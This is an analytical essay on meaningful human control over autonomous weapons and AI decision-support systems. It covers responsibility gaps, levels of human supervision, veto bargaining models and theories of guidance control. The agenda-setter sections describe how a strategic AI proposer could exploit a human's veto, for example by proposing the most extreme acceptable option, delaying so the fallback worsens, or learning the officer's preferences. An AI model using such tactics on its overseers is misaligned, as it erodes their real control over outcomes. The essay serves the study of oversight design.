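# Meaningful human control and the power to veto AI proposals

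## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is the kind and quality of control over a machine's behaviour that people need in order to be responsible for the outcome. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, introduced it in *Killer Robots* (2013) as a demand on the British government. Diplomats adopted the phrase within about a year, and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other machines that act without constant supervision.

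### Autonomous weapons and the loop

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adopts a definition of an autonomous weapon as a robot weapon that, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. There is no generally agreed definition. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) traced part of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which people use for three different things: the relationship between a machine and its human controller, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. A land mine and a toaster are both simple mechanical devices that run unsupervised, but they differ in risk because they perform different tasks.

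Some weapons already in service come close to the definition. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes sensor-fused weapons, which a commander fires over a chosen area. Sensors search the area for objects that match a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. The commander chooses the place and time but has no further control over which object the weapon hits, so it could strike a tractor, a lorry or a school bus that fits the profile.

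Military writers usually describe the human part in such systems by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. Scharre and Horowitz give the standard definitions:

- With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a function for some time, then stops and waits for human input before it continues.
- With a human *on the loop*, the machine performs the function entirely on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene if it fails.
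- With the human *out of the loop*, the machine performs the function on its own and people cannot intervene.

These labels fit single functions better than whole machines. A self-driving car may steer and brake by itself while a passenger still chooses the destination. On-the-loop weapons are common. Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries that have defensive systems with an on-the-loop mode. These systems protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

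### Three objections

Critics of autonomous weapons raised three objections, and they do not stand or fall together.

One argument concerns the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Critics doubted that any robot of the near future could make such judgements. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence treated this as a technical problem that artificial intelligence would probably solve in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that the rules have no technical solution. It argued that nobody can specify how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage, so each case requires a moral judgement by someone who is free to obey the law or break it.

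Not every opponent of these weapons trusts this objection. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of experts who want limits on military robots. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the group did not endorse, one campaigner pointed out that soldiers also misjudge figures in smoke and shadow. A robot that can recognise armed people might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the same roof. If poor discrimination were the only problem, the campaigner concludes, the remedy would be regulation and slow deployment until the technology is good enough. This seems right, because an objection based on what machines cannot do gets weaker as they improve.

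The objection of principle is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however capable it becomes, so it avoids that weakness. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) made a version of this objection in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). They argued that people can grasp the value of a life and feel the weight of taking one, while an inanimate machine can do neither, so leaving the decision to a machine denies the victim's dignity. The ICRAC essayist had earlier proposed the rule "machines shall not decide to kill" and called it the "Principle of Human Control", a forerunner of the later phrase. ICRAC's Berlin Statement of 2010 presented a rule of this kind as its supporters' belief and did not claim to derive it from existing law or philosophy, so it gives little argument to readers who do not already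 share that belief.

The remaining objection is that when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, there may be no one to hold responsible. Only this objection ties control to responsibility, and it has the longest philosophical history.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm done through a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), with mainly civilian machines in mind. He started from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and can select from "a suitable set of available alternative actions".

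Ordinary machines satisfy this condition because the manufacturer and the operator divide the responsibility. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do and answers for any departure from that specification. The operator controls the device within the specification and answers for the results. Machines that learn while in use disrupt this division. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores video images of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle based its decision on data it gathered after landing. In another of his cases, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and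 she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

Societies have long had accidents for which nobody is to blame, and they share the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias thought learning machines were different because they produce such cases routinely. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must permit them.

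Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He asked readers to imagine an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that prisoners would be a burden to guard, and not because of a malfunction or targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible, and found none of these options satisfactory. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it is to blame those who designed it or sent it out, and it is hard to see how a machine could be held responsible. Yet a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, which Sparrow regarded as the least that combatants owe their enemies. He concluded that using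 such weapons would be unethical.

The two arguments concern different machines and reach different conclusions. Sparrow's argument depends on a weapon with something like beliefs and values of its own, and he left open whether one could exist. Matthias's requires only a device that learns, so it is harder to dismiss as science fiction. He also thought that most people would refuse to give up such devices, and that law and morality would therefore have to find a way to deal with the gap.

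Matthias and Sparrow both considered the obvious remedy of having a human check the machine's decisions. Matthias discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he called this solution trivial because the program was meant for places that have no expert. He added that supervision is also impossible when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma for a while, but predicted that the increasing pace of battle would eventually push the human out. Matthias's point about information is more troubling because it applies even while a human still approves each decision.

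### How the phrase entered diplomacy

*Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) dates the wider public debate from November 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch called for a ban. On 23 April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Article 36 hosted the launch and published its paper on British policy the same day (*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

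The paper challenged a government minister's promise to the House of Lords a month earlier that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note made that promise hard to interpret. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, this would be legally no different from an attack by a manned aircraft, provided the supervisor believed on the available information that the attack was lawful. The note added that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this too would be legal if the system could apply the rules properly.

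Article 36 objected that a bare promise of human control rules out almost nothing, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack and listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate *information* about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and the reason why "any specific object has been suggested as a target". A human must start the attack by a positive *action*. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must face *accountability* for the outcome. The phrase about suggested targets shows that the earliest account of meaningful human control already allowed for a person who responds to proposals. Article 36 required this person to know the grounds for a proposal, but not to have any part in making it.

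At least 30 countries had voiced concern about fully autonomous weapons by November 2013, according to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The member states of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first expert meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, where many welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion.

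The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) explained the appeal of the phrase "meaningful human control" in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Diplomats could use it without technical training. It named an aim that many states might share, and it did not require predictions about how robotics would develop. It also fitted the existing law of war, which already assigns responsibility for decisions to people, and it allowed for ethical considerations. UNIDIR did not consider its vagueness a fatal flaw, because treaties on the conduct of war contain other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls "meaningful" a placeholder that could be replaced by "sufficient" or "necessary".

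Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 a year later. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* reports that states agree humans must keep responsibility for decisions on lethal force, but that their consensus goes no further. Even those who wanted to require meaningful human control had not agreed on what makes control meaningful.

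### The man with the button

Everyone who used the phrase agreed that a person who only presses a fire button on a signal does not have meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, asked readers to picture a person in a room who must press a button that fires a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human has fired every shot, yet that person's control over the weapon is "far from meaningful". They credited the philosopher Peter Asaro and Article 36 with similar examples, and Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 had used a fire button and a light. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), made the point one of two premises behind the demand for meaningful human control. The other was that force applied by a machine with no human control at all is unacceptable.

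The man with the button fully meets the definition of being in the loop, because the weapon never fires until he presses the button. His case therefore shows that a person can have a place in a process without controlling it. Accounts differ on what he lacks, which is less obvious.

Horowitz and Scharre thought the operator lacked information, and contrasted him with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has only seconds to decide and knows the target only through sensors and computers. They argued that she is still in control, because she combines those readings with what she knows of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. After surveying weapons in use, they proposed that meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful,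 and the weapon has been tested and the operators trained so that they can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre rejected the stricter standard that ICRAC had called for in 2014, which required full awareness of the target area and a means to abort any attack. They answered that soldiers have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock can't be called back.

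Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered a broader diagnosis. Someone in the loop may lack information "or options to influence the process", and may be able to affect some parts of a chain of events but not others that matter more morally. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* (the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons) and *tracing* (the outcome must be traceable to a suitable human).

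The man could be well informed about each target and still lack options. Suppose he now receives a full file on each target, has time to read it, and may choose not to press the button. He no longer acts by reflex, and most of what Horowitz and Scharre complained about is gone. But whatever switches on the light still determines which targets reach him.

### Approval and rejection

Many people in armed forces and firms now work with AI systems that propose actions, such as a strike on a target or a change to a computer program, and they approve or reject each one. They hold a veto, which lets them stop a proposed action but not replace it with another. Does a veto amount to meaningful human control?

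One possible answer is that a veto is enough. A person who understands a proposal, can refuse it and will answer for the result appears to meet all three of Article 36's requirements. Sparrow thought his dilemma would not arise as long as people kept giving this kind of approval.

The other possible answer is that human reasons must also shape the options. Matthias's condition on responsibility gives this view some support, since it requires a suitable set of alternatives, and "yes" or "no" to a single proposal may not be one. Article 36's treatment of sensor-fused weapons also gives it some support, because it places much of the human control in programming the target profile and choosing the area and time, before there is any particular target to refuse. The hard case for both answers is a person who has full information, ample time and a working veto but had no influence over what the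 machine proposed.

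## Kinds of veto and what each leaves to the proposer

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished a veto, which can only stop a proposed action, from a power to replace that action. His "power of resolving" is the right to make a decision on one's own authority or to amend what others have decided. His "power of rejecting" is the right to annul someone else's decision, and the tribunes of ancient Rome had only this second power. He added that anyone who can reject a decision can also approve it, but that approval only announces that they will not use their power to reject.

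In a hypothetical case, an officer reviews strike proposals from a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The system searches drone video and other intelligence for targets and sends her one proposal at a time, with a target, a weapon and an hour. She has the full file and time to read it. She can approve or reject the proposal, but she cannot choose a smaller weapon or name a different target. If she rejects it, there is no strike. That is the *fallback*, the outcome when a proposal fails. The system is the *proposer* because it fills the *option set*, the actions put before her.

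Her veto could take two forms. Under an *approval requirement*, the strike doesn't go ahead until she approves it. Under an *override window*, it goes ahead unless she stops it in time. Both give her the same power over the same proposals, but if she is still reading when time runs out, the strike goes ahead under an override window and not under an approval requirement.

Approval requirements are now common in ordinary software. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a human. Designers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. They let some through because users who see too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex. The sorting rules therefore determine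 how often the user has a veto.

Some other powers are easy to confuse with a veto, since a person who holds them can usually say no as well:

- *Choosing from a list.* The system sends several strikes and the officer picks one or none. She can replace one strike with another, but only with one that the system has listed.
- *Asking for alternatives.* She rejects a proposal and the system must make another. She has no say in what comes next.
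- *Amending.* She changes part of a proposal, such as the weapon or the hour.
- *Adding an option.* She puts forward a strike of her own.
- *Setting the task.* Before any proposal exists, she decides what the system looks for, where it looks, and how it scores what it finds.

An officer who can amend a proposal or add an option has what Montesquieu called the power of resolving. Setting the task comes close to this power because it shapes every later proposal, even though the officer may not foresee any particular one.

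### Sharkey's five levels

Engineers have graded human control over machines since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and W. L. Verplank published a scale of automation. At one level of a revised version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, a human asks the computer for options and selects one. Further along, there is a level where the computer suggests options, then one where it recommends an option, and then one where it chooses an action and performs it if the human approves.

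Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, adapted research of this kind to weapons. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed classifying weapons by their level of human supervision instead of calling them autonomous or semi-autonomous. He then wrote a short version for diplomats, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, in which he gave a verdict on each of five levels. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini kept the five levels but reworded some and reached more lenient verdicts.

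| Level | Division of work | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target and then starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions only |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a short time to veto | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions only |
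| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks on its own | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejected both forms of veto, the approval requirement (level 3) and the override window (level 4). His reasons come from psychology. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and deliberate reasoning needs time and attention. When people reason automatically, they settle on one reading of a scene and suppress doubt. They invent intentions, so they may think that people loading muck rakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They also fail to consider what evidence is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone checks the surroundings and finds that he is shooting at a wolf after his goats.

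Sharkey thought that an approval requirement encourages this kind of reasoning, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He cited an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. A short override window adds time pressure, which makes the problem worse. His example was the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

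Sharkey also objected to the override window on legal grounds. He argued that a weapon that attacks unless somebody intervenes undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. This objection would apply even if the officer were calm and attentive, because the attack would still go ahead if she were in doubt when the time ran out.

The case against level 3 is weaker. Sharkey's complaint was that the person who approves a target will probably not think hard enough about it, not that she lacks alternatives. An officer with ample time and the habit of questioning every file would escape most of this criticism, though she could still only say yes or no. Choosing from a list is open to the same criticism. Sharkey warned that an operator in a hurry may simply take the top target on a ranked list, which makes level 2 work like level 3. Yet he accepted level 2 on condition that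 the human deliberates, and did not accept level 3 on the same condition. None of his five necessary conditions for meaningful human control concerns who picked the target. They cover awareness of the target area, the ability to notice changes, active thought, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini changed the wording mainly at levels 4 and 5. Their level 4 drops the "restricted time" and describes a program that selects and attacks targets under a supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. Their level 5 adds that the program works from mission goals people set at the planning or activation stage. The change at level 4 matters because Sharkey's definition includes the time pressure he objected to, so a supervisor with a long override window would fit their level 4 but not his.

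They proposed levels 1 and 2 as the default and allowed levels 3 and 4 only where states agree on specific exceptions. An override window could be acceptable for defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets. An approval requirement could be acceptable in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. It could also be acceptable for attacks on military objectives that planners have identified in advance, because people have already made the targeting decisions and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed.

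On this view, a yes or no is enough in this last exception because people chose the targets beforehand. The officer in the running example would not qualify on that ground, since her system finds the targets itself.

### The agenda-setter model

A model from the study of referendums, rather than psychology, settles what a veto is worth to a person who uses it perfectly. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) looks at American communities that vote on public spending. A school board, for example, proposes a budget and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

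Economists usually expected votes of this kind to produce the median voter's preferred budget, because rival candidates would compete to offer it. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that the board is an *agenda setter* with a monopoly on proposals. It can offer voters a take-it-or-leave-it choice, so they cannot hold out for the budget they would like best.

The same reasoning applies to the officer. Suppose a numerical scale measures the total force used against an enemy position in one day. She thinks 6 is the right amount, and that amounts further from 6 in either direction are worse. The developers tuned the decision-support system to favour damage to the enemy, and it scores 11 highest. Artillery is already firing at the position and will continue whatever she decides, so the total will be 3 if she rejects the proposal.

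In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), a fully informed person with a veto and preferences like hers accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to their ideal as the fallback is. Her ideal is 6, so with a fallback of 3 she accepts anything from 3 to 9, assuming, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that she says yes when she is indifferent. A *strategic* proposer picks the option it ranks highest within that range, here 9.

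For any fallback *f* below 6, she accepts everything from *f* to 12 − *f*. The system proposes 12 − *f* or 11, whichever is smaller.

| Fallback | What the officer accepts | What the system proposes | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 | 0 |

The officer has the same veto in every row. If the artillery withdraws, the fallback drops to 0, and she approves a strike at 11 because doing nothing would be worse. If the artillery alone delivers exactly the force she wants, the fallback is 6 and she vetoes any other amount. Romer and Rosenthal concluded the same about budgets. The worse the fallback, the more the agenda setter gains from its monopoly. One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters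 to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a replacement that every voter considers too expensive.

They also found that voters can be better off when the agenda setter may levy some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". In the table, the outcome is three steps from the officer's ideal when the artillery fires without her consent, but five steps away when no force is used without it. Extending her veto to everything makes her worse off because refusing a proposal then leaves her with a worse result.

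In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law usually fixes the fallback and the agenda setter cannot change it. An AI system may have more influence over the fallback. If it sends its proposal so late that the artillery has already moved on, the fallback drops from 3 to 0 and the outcome shifts from 9 to 11, even though the officer has the same veto. The value of a veto therefore depends partly on who controls the fallback.

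The model also shows how much the neighbouring powers add. If the fallback is again 3 and the officer can choose from a list, the system sends her 9, 10 and 11. She would rather have no strike than 10 or 11, so the result is still 9. The list doesn't improve the outcome because the system decides what goes on it. A power to counter-propose helps her much more. If she can add a strike of her own and order it without the system's consent, she gets 6. She can also get 6 by amending the proposal, or by setting the task if she can adjust the scoring to peak at 6.

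A veto thus guarantees the officer an outcome that she considers no worse than the fallback, however far the system's aims depart from hers. It does not guarantee her anything better. At 9 she is exactly as well off as she would have been at 3, so the proposer gets all the benefit of reaching an agreement.

Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) illustrates the floor with a small experiment in which copies of one language model represented three groups. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and a single "no" left every group with its fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback was worth 42 points to the requester's group. The requester asked for a plan worth 58 to its group, which would also have benefited the other two groups. The proposer instead put forward a plan worth 77 to its own group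 and 33 to the requester's. The requester voted no, and every group got its fallback.

Across 120 votes in the final experiment, 83 proposals would have reduced the points of the requester's group, and the requester blocked all 83. In every game, the requester had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but only the proposer could put that plan to a vote. The proposers also chose poor strategies. In the game just described, another plan would have passed and given the proposer's group 57 points, compared with its fallback of 41. The same model played every role and no humans took part, so the experiment illustrates the logic of a veto but does not show how officers would behave.

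### When the assumptions fail

The officer's numbers depend on three assumptions: both sides have full information, the system makes a single proposal, and it chooses that proposal strategically. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Dropping an assumption can help or hurt the person with the veto.

Suppose the system does not know the officer's ideal. A proposal of 9 is now risky, because she may want less force and reject it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) examines which procedure is best for a proposer with this uncertainty. Often it is to offer a menu of everything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. Here the menu runs from 3 to 11, and the officer picks 6, which is exactly what she wants. The system offers her this choice even though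 its aims have not changed, because the threat of a veto makes a wide menu its best option.

This holds, for example, when the other side's possible ideals become less likely the closer they are to the proposer's ideal and the further they are from the fallback. Kartik and colleagues found that a proposer that expects the other side to agree with it offers a narrower menu, and in some cases only its own favourite. The officer therefore benefits from being hard to predict. A strategic system that learned her preferences from her past decisions could go back to proposing 9.

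The officer's lack of information is more damaging. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a responder who can veto a proposal but may be unable to evaluate it. In their main example, the proposer privately sees eight possible policies. Each has a random value *x*, which is 1 on average, and gives the proposer *x* and the responder 2 − *x*. If the responder vetoes, both get 0, so any policy with *x* below 2 benefits both. The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. Otherwise she knows only that the proposer picked it.

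In the only stable result, she approves at random some of the proposals that she cannot evaluate. If she approved them all, the proposer would too often pick policies that benefit him alone. If she refused them all, he would have no reason to propose such policies, and his proposals would become safe to approve. In the stable result, he offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, yet she approves only about 17% of the proposals that she cannot evaluate. Including those she can evaluate, about a third of all proposals pass. If a lottery picked the policy instead, her average payoff would rise from 0.10 to 1.03, and his from 0.58 to 0.90.

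If a person cannot judge the proposals she approves, the guarantee holds only on average. Some of the proposals she approves leave her worse off than the fallback, and her justified suspicion leads her to reject many good ones. This supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirement that operators be told why a system suggests a course of action. That knowledge can also benefit the proposer, because operators who have it approve more of its good proposals.

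Ali and colleagues also examined lists, and their results complicate Sharkey's preference for level 2. A list that covers a large share of the available policies restores trust, because the proposer has to include some that he would have preferred to leave out. If the list is short compared with the pool, the proposer can include one decent option for a responder who can tell the difference and fill the other places with his own favourites. That responder still benefits, because she can pick out the decent option, but one who cannot tell the difference does best to refuse them all. In their example with a large pool, the list has to cover at least 37% of the policies before such a responder will pick one blindly, which is far more than a list of three targets from a pool of hundreds would cover.

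An officer who can ask for alternatives is no longer limited to a single proposal. With full information and a known number of rounds, this doesn't help her. The system will offer 9 in the last round, which is worth no more to her than the fallback, so she gains nothing by refusing 9 earlier. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that when the proposer is unsure what the person with the veto wants, that person has a reason to reject even proposals she prefers to the fallback, in order to get better ones. The system can then learn something about the officer's ideal from her refusals, though she may have to risk losing a good strike.

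The strategic assumption can hold for software that has no intentions. It requires a scoring rule that differs from the officer's values and a process that filters out proposals she would refuse. Training a system on her approvals could supply that process. A system without the filter would propose 11. She would refuse, and the total would stay at 3, which is as far from her ideal as 9. Judged by her own values, she is therefore no better or worse off with the filtering system than with the naive one.

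### When the proposer shares the human's aims

If the system's scoring also peaks at 6, the officer's ideal, it proposes 6 whatever the fallback is. She doesn't need to amend anything, and her veto only protects her against mistakes. In this case a narrow option set does her no harm and may help.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent scored every available action. The support system then removed the actions that scored too far below the best one, and the player had to choose from the rest. The researchers could vary the cut-off to leave the player anything from one action to all of them, and they developed an algorithm to find the setting that produced the best results. Their 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. Players with narrowed choices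 scored about 30% higher than people who played alone, and over 2% higher than the AI agent by itself.

These players had less freedom than the officer in one respect, since they could not refuse the system's selection and fall back on something else. They did better anyway, because the game's score defined success for both them and the AI agent. The harm in the officer's example therefore comes from the gap between her ideal and the system's, and a limited set of options allows that gap to affect the outcome. But the experiment measured performance, and a good result does not show that the players controlled it in the sense that responsibility requires.

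An officer may also find it hard to tell which kind of system she has. With a fallback of 3, she approves every proposal from a system whose scoring peaks at 6 and every proposal from a strategic system whose scoring peaks at 11, so her record of approvals is the same in both cases. The first system proposes 6 and the second proposes 9, but she can infer a conflict of aims from a 9 only if she knows that the system could have proposed 6.

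## Whether an unused power to intervene is already control

A person with a veto may go for weeks without using it. If she would have stopped a bad proposal but none came, she may seem to have been in control all along. The theory most often used to judge such claims comes from the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published it in full in 1998 to explain what makes people responsible for their everyday actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later based their tracking and tracing conditions on it.

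Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly because it assumes little. Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to act free of causal influence. On that view, handing part of a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza are *compatibilists*, who hold that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a compatibilist can accept a machine's involvement in a decision without concluding that human responsibility for it has disappeared.

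### Two kinds of control over a car

In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) distinguished two kinds of control with the example of a driver who steers his car to the right. The driver has *guidance control* because he actually steers the car there. He also has *regulative control* because he could have steered it left instead. In another version, the steering has a hidden fault that would send the car right even if he tried to turn some other way. Unaware of the fault, he turns right as before. He still has guidance control, since the fault plays no part in what happens, but he lacks regulative control because he cannot send the car anywhere else.

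In the 1998 book, a driving instructor takes the place of the fault. Sally is driving a car with dual controls and turns right for her own reasons. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, but she shows none and he never touches his controls. Sally therefore has guidance control without regulative control.

Fischer concludes that responsibility requires only guidance control. In another of his examples, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and jumps in to save it. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to deserve praise, because the guilt had no influence on what he did.

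Critics can reply that people in such cases always have some alternative. John Locke imagined a man who chooses to stay in a room, unaware that the door is locked. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, concedes that this man could have tried the door. Harry Frankfurt devised cases meant to remove even that option. In them, someone stands ready to interfere with a person's brain at the first inclination to choose differently. Fischer adds that any remaining alternative, such as having that first inclination, is too slight to be the basis of the person's responsibility. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, an essay for a university philosophy course, cites two philosophers who object to the cases themselves. Maria Alvarez questions whether they are possible, and Helen Steward denies that they describe the kind of action that responsibility requires.

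If Fischer is right, the power to veto a strike doesn't settle whether an officer is responsible for it. Matthias thought that a responsible person needs a suitable set of alternatives, which would count against an officer who can only say yes or no. On Fischer's view, she may not need them. But a veto is itself an alternative, since she can use it to prevent the strike, and if alternatives don't make people responsible, merely holding a veto doesn't either. Her responsibility would depend instead on how the strike came about and what part her reasoning had in it.

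### When a mechanism responds to reasons

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action comes about, for instance through ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming urge.

Testing a mechanism means keeping it fixed in imagination and changing the reasons. The test covers two abilities. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one has recognised. Fischer compares three standards:

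- *Strong responsiveness.* If there were sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- *Weak responsiveness.* There is at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which she has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.
- *Moderate responsiveness.* She meets the weak standard, and the reasons she recognises also form a minimally coherent pattern.

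The strong standard would excuse too many people, including someone who sees why she should act differently but fails to do so because her will is weak. We normally hold her responsible. The moderate standard therefore requires a good ability to recognize reasons but very little ability to act on them.

The person need not be able to bring about the imagined situations, because they only show what her actual mechanism is like. Similarly, a glass in a padded case is fragile even if nobody can drop it. Fischer can therefore discuss what Sally would do in other circumstances without implying that she has the power to turn left.

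A responsive mechanism could still belong to someone else, for example if a hypnotist planted it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the person to have taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and she must base both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knows the method is random and chose to rely on it.

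### What the instructor controls

A more ordinary instructor lets Sally choose the route but would brake if she were about to hit someone. She turns right while he watches and does nothing. In a 1997 article, Fischer extends guidance control to omissions like his. A person has guidance control of a failure to act if the failure comes from his own responsive mechanism and the result would have been different had he acted. The instructor meets both conditions, because he would have braked for a cyclist and braking would have stopped the car. He is therefore responsible for letting the turn happen.

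The ordinary instructor can prevent the turn but doesn't guide it, because Sally's deliberation, not his, explains why the car went right and not left. When Fischer's original instructor is in the car, Sally guides the turn but cannot prevent it. A person can therefore have either guidance or the power to stop without having the other.

An officer whose approval is required does more than the instructor, because the strike happens only if she says yes. Fischer's test for the consequences of an action has two stages. The person's movement must come from a responsive mechanism, and the outcome must depend on that movement, leaving aside any backup causes that never operated. An officer who reads the file and presses "approve" passes both stages if she would have refused for a good reason and her refusal would have prevented the strike. She then has guidance control over the fact that the strike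 goes ahead, even though she had no other strike to choose, which supports the view that a veto is enough.

The officer's deliberation still does not explain why the proposal named this target, this weapon and this hour. In the driving lesson, Sally guided the choice of direction, but in the officer's case software has her role. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can properly meet Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. If Battaglia is right, the software does not guide the selection in the sense that responsibility requires, and nobody does unless the people who built or tasked the system do.

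Fischer's tests also distinguish the two forms of veto when the veto doesn't work and the officer doesn't know it. Suppose her reject button is faulty, and pressing it would launch the strike by another route. Unaware of this, she studies the file and approves, and her approval launches the strike. Like the driver with the faulty steering, she has guidance control of the strike although she could not have prevented it, because the backup route played no part.

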